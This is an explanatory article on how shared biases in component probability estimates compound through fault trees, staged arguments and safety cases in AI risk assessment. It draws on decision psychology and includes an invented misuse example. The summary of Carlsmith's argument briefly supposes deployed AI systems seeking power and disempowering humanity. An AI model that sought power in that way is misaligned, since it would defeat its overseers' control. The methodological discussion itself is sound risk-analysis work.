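# How small biases in many component estimates compound in structured AI risk assessments

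## What a structured risk assessment is and what bias in it means

A structured risk assessment splits a question too large to judge all at once, such as how likely an AI system is to help cause a disaster, into smaller questions. Analysts give each event, step or claim a probability or a quantity (a component estimate) and combine these by fixed rules into one figure (the aggregate estimate). Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long worked this way, and people who study the risks of advanced AI have adopted their methods, partly because AI has so few past disasters to count. The approach is appealing because critics can check each component estimate separately. But the component estimates may all be slightly wrong in the same direction, and the aggregate can then be wrong by a lot or by hardly anything, depending on how they are combined.

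A well-known AI example is the six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each step and estimated about a 5 per cent chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to above 10 per cent.

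Small changes at each step are enough to double the final estimate. If all six probabilities were equal, each would be about 0.61 for a product of 5 per cent and about 0.68 for a product of 10 per cent. Few people could claim to tell a 61 per cent chance from a 68 per cent one on a question like whether developers will have strong incentives to build such systems.

### Fault trees and event trees

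A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller events can combine to cause an unwanted one. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) teaches analysts to start with one unwanted event, called the top event, and trace its causes, then the causes of those, until they reach events simple enough to estimate directly. Gates connect the levels of the tree. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

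NASA cautions that a fault tree covers only a single top event and the faults that the analyst considers realistic, not everything that could go wrong with a system.

Event trees run the other way. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model), and follows the branches forward to their outcomes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) draw on both traditions in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain is completed, and the harm if it is. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, that means estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and the damage in dollars. So component estimates need not all be probabilities,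 and the aggregate may be a sum of money per year.

### The rules for combining probabilities

Two rules do nearly all the work:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the chance of B in cases where A has happened. If A makes no difference to B, the two events are independent and P(B given A) equals P(B). Analysts often assume independence because it is convenient, but under an AND gate this can cause large errors. If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. If the second fails whenever the first does, the probability that both fail is 0.1, ten times higher.

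Large trees need to be simplified before anyone can calculate with them, usually by finding their minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of component events that is enough to cause the top event, with no event that could be left out. If D happens whenever A occurs together with either B or C, the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. All three events together would also cause D, but that combination is not minimal because either B or C could be removed. If a cut set contains only one event, that event is a single point of failure. Trees that look different but represent the same logic have the same minimal cut sets.

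The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities in it, each conditional on the earlier ones where the events depend on one another. To get the top event, analysts usually just add up the cut sets:

P(top event) ≈ P(cut set 1) + P(cut set 2) + …

This is the rare-event approximation. It leaves out the subtraction in the OR rule, so it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, and any error it introduces is an overestimate. The error is small for two independent events of probability 0.05, where the sum is 0.10 and the exact answer is 0.0975, but large when each has probability 0.5, where the sum is 1 and the exact answer is 0.75. NASA says the approximation is accurate to within about 10 per cent when the basic events all have probabilities below 0.1, and advises a more exact method once the cut sets add up to more than 0.1. This guidance covers only the error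 from adding cut sets. An analyst who wrongly treats dependent events within a cut set as independent can still get a figure that is far too low.

### Staged arguments

A staged argument multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. In fault-tree terms it is one minimal cut set with its events in order. Carlsmith's six steps are, in short:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over humans would bring them.
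2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
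6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The conditions are easy to forget when reading down such a list. Step 5 is the probability that humanity loses control, given that the first four steps have already come true: the systems exist, companies want them, safe ones are hard to make, and some have already done enormous damage. A reader who estimates the unconditional probability instead will put in a lower number, and will in effect count any doubts about the earlier steps twice.

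A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so each added step either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The EA Forum wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive because every condition must hold. It contrasts this with a disjunctive model by Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. The total probability in a disjunctive model is at least as large as the largest single probability. The entry notes that both models are simplifications. A disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone, and most real assessments probably combine the two structures in this way.

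### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually ends in a verdict, whereas fault trees and staged arguments end in a figure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted it. One common layout, also used in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that deploying a model poses no unacceptable risk of misuse. Narrower claims support it, test results and audits provide the evidence for those, and the arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims.

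The frontier AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

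Some safety engineers, including Feakins and colleagues, object that most AI safety cases come at the end, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers develop the case alongside the design, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices they made throughout the process, of which testing is one part. Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case template that placed evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting the two. This omission makes bias harder to find, because a reader would use that argument to check how far a test result bears on the claim.

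A safety case does not replace a risk estimate either. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that safety cases are not meant to map every path to harm or to estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The paper suggests that developers build risk models and that regulators compare the results with a tolerance, a level of risk that society has agreed in advance to accept. The models can then serve as evidence in a safety case. Some researchers also assign probabilities to the safety case's claims, and its conclusion then depends on the same arithmetic as a fault tree.

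### An invented example with two routes

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer wants to estimate the probability of serious misuse of a model over a fixed period of deployment, and assumes that somebody will try. Misuse can happen by two routes. On route 1, a user gets past the safeguards of the public service. On route 2, a thief steals the model's weights, and the safeguards no longer matter.

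| Route | Component event | Component estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's refusals fail | 0.1 |
| 1 | Account screening fails, given that refusals failed | 0.1 |
| 1 | The attempt succeeds, given that both safeguards failed | 0.2 |
| 2 | A thief steals the weights | 0.02 |
| 2 | The thief causes serious harm, given the theft | 0.25 |

Route 1 has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, and route 2 has probability 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Adding them gives a total of about 0.007. If the routes are independent, the exact figure is 0.00699. The rare-event approximation is this close because both routes are rare, even though two of the inputs are well above 0.1. The developer's tolerance is 0.01, so the model passes on these figures.

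As a fault tree, this example is an OR gate above two AND gates, with one minimal cut set of three events and one of two. An event tree for route 2 would start at the theft and split its probability of 0.02 into 0.005 with serious harm and 0.015 without. Route 1 alone, read from top to bottom, is a staged argument. In a safety case, the top claim would be that the chance of serious misuse is below 0.01. A narrower claim for each route would support it, and the evidence underneath would be the results of security audits around the weights and of attempts to break the refusals.

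### Bias, random error and uncertainty

We can write each component estimate as the right value times an error factor. For example, an estimate of 0.08 where 0.10 would have been right has a factor of 0.8. Random error is variation in these factors that is as likely to be high as low and is unrelated from one estimate to the next, so most of it averages out over enough estimates. Errors that share a source cancel less. Bias is a consistent tendency to err in one direction, which averaging does not remove. If the factors centre on 0.8 instead of 1, collecting more estimates of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

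Bias is different from the uncertainty that an analyst states. Suppose the analyst estimates the probability that refusals fail as 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.2, and the right value is 0.15. The range contains the right value, but the central estimate is too low. If the right value lies in the upper half of the range for nearly every component, the assessment is biased even though every range contains the right value. Widening the ranges without moving the central estimates would not remove this bias.

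Nuclear regulators have sorted uncertainty more finely. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's name for large models made of fault trees and event trees. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of events like a pump failing, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what analysts know. Epistemic uncertainty has three types:

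- parameter uncertainty, about the values of the inputs;
- model uncertainty, about which of several defensible ways to represent the system is right;
- completeness uncertainty, about contributors to risk that the model omits, whether or not anyone knows of them.

A range around an input expresses only parameter uncertainty, but bias can enter through any of the three kinds of uncertainty. In the two-route example, a developer who overlooked a third route to misuse would get a figure that is too low even if all five inputs were perfect. The NRC also wants analysts to ask whether a model's level of detail has biased the results, which people rarely discuss when they argue over individual numbers.

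### When nobody may ever see the event

The meaning of bias is fairly clear for a bathroom scale but much less clear for a probability estimate, such as a 0.02 chance that a thief steals a model's weights. The theft will either happen or not, and both outcomes are compatible with 0.02. If the period ends without a theft, that is little evidence about whether the right figure was 0.02 or 0.04.

One way to define bias is by an assessor's record rather than by a single estimate. Assessors are well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the events to which they give a 10 per cent chance occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 200 unrelated events, and 30 of them happen. If the assessor were well calibrated, we would expect about 20, and 30 or more would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so the record suggests that the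 assessor tends to give probabilities that are too low. This test doesn't require any particular event to occur. It works best for frequent events, such as refusals failing in tests. Applying it to the theft of model weights requires assuming that a bias found on ordinary questions carries over to rare and unfamiliar ones, which is open to doubt.

The other answer is to compare the estimate with a better-informed one, made later or by someone with more data. A single revision, such as Carlsmith's from about 5 to more than 10 per cent, is weak evidence of bias. The earlier figure may have been reasonable given what Carlsmith knew in 2021, and the rise may have been due to news that nobody could have foreseen. The later values that an unbiased estimate might take, weighted by probability, should average out to its present value. A 5 per cent estimate can meet that condition and still have some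 chance of doubling, provided that the chances of its falling make up for it. If ten assessors of ten unrelated risks all had to raise their figures as better information came in, it would be hard to put that down to luck.

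## Where small biases in component estimates come from

Nobody can yet check most AI risk estimates against outcomes, but psychologists have spent fifty years asking people questions with known answers, such as how many marbles in a box are striped or how many Americans die of botulism in a year. People's errors on these questions are often mostly too high or mostly too low, depending on the kind of question and its wording. Assessors add further biases when they build in safety margins, have a stake in the answer or overlook a route to harm.

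### Judging compound events

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), subjects chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several. A combined gamble might pay out if the player draws a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so a coin toss is a slightly better bet. Subjects overestimated the probability of combinations in which every event must happen and underestimated it for those in which one event is enough. In both cases the estimate stays too close to the probability of the component events. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which it can never be, and that their answers look like averages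 of the two probabilities.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance that two events both happen. Twenty-nine students in Basel watched a computer draw solid and striped marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given type from one box, or a given pair from two. Their single-box estimates were too high by 0.03 on average, and their estimates for pairs by 0.18. After a second round of draws, the single-box estimates followed the true values more closely, but the estimates for pairs were still 0.17 too high. Most students seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower one gives 0.56, while the correct answer is 0.40. In a second experiment,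 memory aids for the component probabilities reduced the error.

A fault tree replaces this kind of intuition with arithmetic, but the error can still enter through any component estimate that treats a combination of events as one event. In the two-route example, stealing the weights requires getting into the network, finding the files and copying them out unnoticed, so an assessor who gives the theft a single figure will probably set it too high. Refusals fail if any one of many tricks gets past them, so a single figure for that failure will probably be too low.

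The strength of the error varies a lot. Its extreme form is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report rates of 80 per cent or more for some events and very low rates for others. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a classic test with two character sketches on 1,032 people and found the effect for only one of the sketches. An assessor therefore can't apply a standard correction.

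### Missing branches and divided questions

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012) describes an experiment on the reasons a car fails to start. Some people saw a tree with six named kinds of fault and a branch for "all other problems", and divided 100 failures among the seven. Others saw a pruned tree with only three of the six. They should have added the share of the missing faults to "all other problems", but they added only a little of it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures below, where the expected share comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

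| Subjects | Branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Lay people | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People who saw a pruned tree assigned most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. Lay people blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures when they saw the full tree and for 43 per cent when they saw the first pruned one. In a follow-up, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures less likely overall.

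The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16 per cent for lay people with the same branches removed, though there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

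Some of this may be reasonable, since a person handed an official-looking diagram may well assume that it shows the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested that explanation against two others: that the missing causes don't come to mind, and that the branches are ambiguous. If trust in the diagram explains the shortfall, the analysts who drew the tree should be less prone to it than their readers, but if the missing causes don't come to mind, the analysts are just as prone to it.

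Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers the general explanation that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and usually give a higher figure when the description lists the possibilities separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues' *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) tested this by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", to which they assigned 50 per cent on average. The other half saw three more named diagnoses, and assigned an average total of 69 per cent to those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

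People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome when it has several alternatives that nobody names. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians each estimated the chance of one of four possible outcomes for a heart-attack patient. The four average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent but came to 164. Medical students in Toronto saw the same case with only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it. Half estimated the chance of survival and half the chance of death. Their two averages added up to 99 per cent, so people don't simply inflate every probability they are asked to estimate.

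The wording of a question can change how people divide it into possibilities. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), and the second suggests seven. People who know little about a question tend to spread probability evenly over the possibilities they have in mind. The effect shrinks with knowledge, but it persisted in a study where people read part of a recommendation letter before judging a job candidate's chances. The median answer was 0.40 under the two-way wording and 0.23 under the other.

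Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed their findings, but found no consistent effect when people chose between bets. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that seven of the eleven effects were in the same direction as the originals but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

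Spelling out the possibilities can also push estimates down. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples didn't change estimates, but naming unusual ones lowered them. On that evidence, "theft by a cleaner or by anyone else" might get a lower estimate than "theft". Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which separate estimates of all the possibilities add up to less than 1.

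Readers of a finished assessment may also react to its details. People tend to judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every pathway to it, but *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) traced much of this effect to a small subset of people who give extremely low answers.

### Anchors and extreme probabilities

An anchor is a number that people have in mind before they make an estimate, and it shifts the estimate towards itself. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) made the idea well known. In their most famous demonstration, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, which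 would also explain why estimates of compound events stay near the probabilities of their components. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* challenges this explanation, reporting no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. The effect matters more for risk assessment than its cause, because last year's figure or a sample value on the form can shift the answer of every expert who sees it.

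People also avoid giving probabilities near 0 or 1. In the Basel experiment, 5 per cent of the marbles in the black box were striped, and the students had seen samples with exactly this proportion, yet their average estimate was 24 per cent. They put the share of solid marbles in the same box at 83 per cent, when it was 95. Estimates of how many Americans die each year from various causes show a similar pattern. Slovic and colleagues list an estimate of 183 deaths from botulism, against about 2 in the statistics, and fewer than 24,000 from heart disease, against 738,000. People gave especially high estimates for vivid causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people could not avoid these biases even when told to.

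Random error alone could produce this pull towards the middle. Costello and Watts argue that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory and sometimes misread one. If they misread one case in ten, a true 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, because non-events far outnumber events and so account for most of the misreadings. Likewise, 0.95 becomes 0.86. Nilsson and colleagues found evidence against random fluctuation as the explanation of the conjunction fallacy, since students whose answers varied more between occasions did not commit it more often.

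People tend to underestimate the chance that they are wrong. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, and at a million to 1, 90 per cent of the time. A tiny failure probability that rests on an engineer's confidence in a design may therefore be far too low, even though people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen.

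Overconfidence also makes ranges too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it.

### Deliberate caution, incentives and omissions

Safety engineers often bias their estimates on purpose. El-Shanawany writes in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* that nuclear risk models usually take cautious values from the physical analyses behind them, and that this caution is often hidden. In a made-up example from the paper, an operator must start a backup system. The cautious model allows 3 hours, although 12 to 18 hours is most likely. With 3 hours the operator fails with probability 0.001, and averaging over the times that might really be available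 lowers this to about 0.00065.

The cautious figure makes the operator the largest contributor to system failure. With the realistic figure, the largest contributor is a valve that sticks with probability 0.0009, but the total failure probability falls by only about 17 per cent. The cautious figure would therefore mislead someone deciding what to fix first much more than someone who only wanted the total.

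The NRC warns that the degree of caution in risk estimates differs between hazard groups, such as equipment faults, fires and earthquakes. If analysts add these estimates together, fire may look like the main danger only because the fire specialists used the widest margins. An AI assessment could similarly overstate biological risk relative to cyber risk if the biology team assumed a highly skilled attacker and the cyber team assumed an average one.

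An assessor's interests can bias estimates in either direction. A developer that wants to release a model gains from a low figure, and a group that raises money to fight a danger gains from a high one. This bias can arise without dishonesty. In the two-route example, the total was 0.007 and the tolerance was 0.01. If the first calculation had given 0.012, the developer would have rechecked the inputs for excessive caution, but with 0.007 it has no such reason to check. Over many assessments, developers will find more errors that raise the figure than errors that lower it, so their inputs will be biased low.

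Omissions usually make the risk look smaller, because adding a missing route to harm can only raise the total. But an analyst who forgets a safeguard, or leaves a necessary step out of a staged argument, overstates the risk. Slovic and colleagues collected cases of experts overlooking routes to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. In another case, dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses went up.

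Published AI risk scenarios have gaps of this kind. Touzet and colleagues find that these scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

### Whether decomposition helps

In a rough comparison using the Basel data, dividing the question removed most of the average error. A draw from the black box and a draw from the yellow box have four possible joint outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 1. Multiplying the students' average single-box estimates gives four products that add up to about 1.17, so each is about 0.04 too high on average. When the students judged pairs directly, across all the boxes, their estimates were 0.17 or 0.18 too high.

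The students' estimates were less reliable for the rarest outcome, however, which was drawing two striped marbles. The true chance of this is 0.0025, but the product of their estimates is 0.065, about 26 times too high, because their estimates for both boxes had moved towards the middle. Assessors of catastrophic risk are usually interested in the rarest outcomes.

In the heart-attack case, the two methods gave very different estimates of the chance that the patient would die within ten years. The physicians who judged whether the patient would survive longer than that said 69 per cent, which implies a 31 per cent chance of dying sooner. Three other groups judged the chances of death in hospital, within a year, and between one and ten years, and their average estimates add up to 95 per cent. All four groups gave figures above the frequencies in the medical literature, so the true chance was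 between 31 and 95 per cent.

Decomposition seems to help when people have seen the component events often and arithmetic replaces a step they would do badly. It is riskier when several people each judge one item on a list and nobody checks that the answers fit together. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. The studies of marbles and heart attacks involve familiar things with plenty of data, so their results may not carry over to events that have never happened.

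### What makes a bias run through a whole assessment

Biases from separate sources can partly cancel, for instance when one expert is too cautious and another too confident. They cancel much less when every component estimate comes from the same framing, data, team or model.

The way a question is framed can change the estimate a great deal. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups how deadly various conditions are, phrasing the question differently for each group, and converted the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected. Slovic and colleagues reproduce the results, some of which are below.

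| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of every 100,000 people affected, how many die? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| Given how many people had it, how many died? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| For each person who dies, how many survive? | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Given how many people died, how many survived? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Actual figure | 1 | 800 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest average answer was about 210 times the lowest. The errors from each question also ran mostly in one direction. Asking how many people survive for each death gave a figure below the true one for 11 of the study's 13 conditions. Asking how many survived, given the number of deaths, gave a figure above the true one for 11 of the 13. An assessor who used either question throughout would have produced biased inputs even if all the arithmetic were correct.

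Shared data can have the same effect. Two US newspapers on opposite coasts ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred correlated closely with the newspapers' coverage. Slovic and colleagues caution that readers' existing concerns may also influence what editors print. Experts who have all read the same few AI incident reports may be similarly influenced by them.

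Members of a team share methods as well as reading material. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, set its ranges using a procedure that psychologists had found to produce overconfidence. Official reviewers in 1978 were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Calibration training for experts can reduce such errors, although a 20-minute lecture on odds and probabilities improved performance only somewhat.

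A language model that supplies all the probabilities is an even more concentrated source of bias. Researchers have already compared simulated experts with human ones on cyber risk. The psychologists tested people, so their results do not show which way a model is biased, but the same tests would work on a model. An assessor can ask it for the probability of an event and of its opposite, for each of several exclusive outcomes in separate sessions, and for the same rate in several formats, then check whether the answers are consistent. Consistent answers could still be wrong. Averaging a hundred answers from the same model reduces their random variation but not the model's bias.

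## How a bias passes through AND and OR combinations

Suppose every component estimate is 10 per cent too low, perhaps because they all came from one team or one language model. Adding ten such estimates gives a total that is also 10 per cent too low, but multiplying them gives only about a third of the right figure.

### Products

Each component estimate is the right value times an error factor. When an analyst multiplies n estimates, the right values and the error factors separate:

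(p₁f₁)(p₂f₂)…(pₙfₙ) = (p₁p₂…pₙ) × (f₁f₂…fₙ)

Multiplying component estimates also multiplies their error factors. Ten factors of 0.9 make the aggregate about 0.35 times its correct value (0.9¹⁰), and ten factors of 1.1 make it about 2.6 times its correct value. This holds for both probabilities and quantities such as dollars.

When estimates are multiplied, independent random errors grow much more slowly than a shared bias. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a shared bias adds the same amount to that sum n times. Independent errors partly cancel. Their variances (squared spreads) add up, so the spread grows only with the square root of n. With ten estimates and independent errors of 10 per cent, the spread of the product is about 10 × √10, or 32 per cent.

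A small bias in each estimate can matter a great deal when many estimates are combined. If each estimate has bias b and random error s, the two contribute about equally to the total error once the number of factors reaches (s/b)². With a bias of 5 per cent and random errors of 20 per cent, that happens at 16 factors, yet someone checking a single estimate would probably not spot the bias.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each of which multiplies three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) by the success probabilities of the attack's steps. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from a language model playing five different experts. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones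 on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times the language model's. Three quantities that are each 54 per cent lower are enough to produce a tenfold gap. Murray and colleagues think the language model's totals may be too low, but there are no outcomes to check either set against.

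Leaving out a necessary step has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1. If the step's correct probability is 0.5, the product is twice what it should be.

### Sums

For rare alternatives joined by an OR gate, analysts add the probabilities. Let wᵢ be each alternative's share of the right total. Then

estimated total ÷ right total = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The total's error factor is a weighted average of the error factors of the alternatives, so the total can't be further off, in relative terms, than the worst of them. If every alternative is 10 per cent too low, the total is also 10 per cent too low, however many alternatives there are.

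| How ten estimates combine | Every estimate 10% too low | Independent random errors of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Result 65% too low | Spread of about 32% |
| Addition, all of equal size | Result 10% too low | Spread of about 3% |

Random errors partly cancel in a sum, but less so when one alternative is much larger than the rest. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, shows that the relative spread of a sum of independent cut sets never exceeds that of its most uncertain member and depends mainly on the largest cut sets. Similarly, if one route accounts for 90 per cent of the risk, the total has nearly the same bias as that route, and estimating the other routes more carefully will hardly improve the total.

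Addition stops small biases from compounding, but it does not protect the total from a large error in a major route. For example, a route that the analyst forgot has an error factor of zero. If that route accounts for 30 per cent of the correct total, the estimate is 30 per cent too low, and if it accounts for nearly all of the total, the estimate is worthless.

### Trees that mix the two

Most fault trees multiply within each minimal cut set and then add the cut sets together. To find the effect of a shared bias, suppose that every right value is (1 + b) times its estimate. A cut set with k probabilities in it is then too low by a factor of (1 + b)ᵏ, which for small b is about 1 + kb. Adding the cut sets, with sᵢ as each one's share of the estimated total, gives

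relative change in the total ≈ b × (s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the elasticity to a shared bias, which is the percentage change in the aggregate when every input changes by one per cent. It equals the average number of factors per minimal cut set, weighted by each set's share of the risk.

In the two-route example, route 1 has three factors and contributes 0.002 of the total of 0.007. Route 2 has two factors and contributes 0.005. The elasticity is (2/7) × 3 + (5/7) × 2 = 16/7, or about 2.29. If every input is really 20 per cent higher, the exact total is

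0.002 × 1.2³ + 0.005 × 1.2² = 0.003456 + 0.0072 ≈ 0.0107

This is above the developer's tolerance of 0.01, so a model that passed should have failed. A shared bias of 17 per cent would have been enough to cause this error. For a 20 per cent bias, the elasticity alone predicts a rise of 46 per cent. The actual rise is 52 per cent, mainly because the increases compound. Two factors that are each 20 per cent higher raise their product by 44 per cent, not 40.

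The elasticity depends on the size of the cut sets that account for the risk, not on the number of boxes in the diagram. A tree with a thousand cut sets of two events each has an elasticity of 2, and one in which single points of failure account for all the risk has an elasticity of 1. Systems that rely on many layers of defence have the highest elasticity, so their very low risk figures are the most exposed to a shared bias. If five safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.1, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If each one really fails with probability 0.15, the chance is 7.6 times as high.

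Changing one input at a time and adding up the effects gives the same elasticity. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, notes that the criticality importance of an event in reliability engineering is the same as elasticity in economics. In the example, the elasticity is 2/7 for each of the three inputs on route 1 and 5/7 for each of the two on route 2, for a total of 16/7.

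### Probabilities near 1

These rules are accurate for rare events but not for likely ones. An estimate of 0.9 can't be 20 per cent too low, since the right value would be 1.125. Adding the probabilities of alternatives also gives the wrong answer when the events are likely. If two independent alternatives are each estimated at 0.5 and the right value for each is 0.6, correcting both estimates raises the chance of at least one from 0.75 to 0.84. That is an increase of 12 per cent, although each input rose by 20 per cent.

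For trees with many likely events, NASA describes an exact method, the binary decision diagram, which divides the ways to reach the top event into paths that can't happen together. If the top event occurs when C happens, or when A and B both happen, there are three such paths: A with B, A with C but without B, and C without A. The probability of the top event is the sum of their probabilities. Two of the paths include the probability that an event does not happen, which is too high when the estimate for that event is too low, so part of a shared bias cancels.

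In an OR combination, a bias that has a modest effect on the chance of disaster can have a large effect on the chance of avoiding it. Suppose a disaster can happen in ten independent ways, each with an estimated probability of 0.1 and a correct probability of 0.15. Correcting the estimates raises the chance of disaster from 65 to 80 per cent, which looks modest. But the chance of avoiding all ten is a product of ten factors, and it falls from 35 to 20 per cent, a drop of almost half.

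A shift in log-odds can describe a bias across the whole range of probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Shifting every log-odds figure by the same amount multiplies all the odds by the same factor and keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of raising the odds by half.

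| Original probability | New probability | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | +49% |
| 0.10 | 0.143 | +43% |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | +20% |
| 0.90 | 0.931 | +3% |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | +0.3% |

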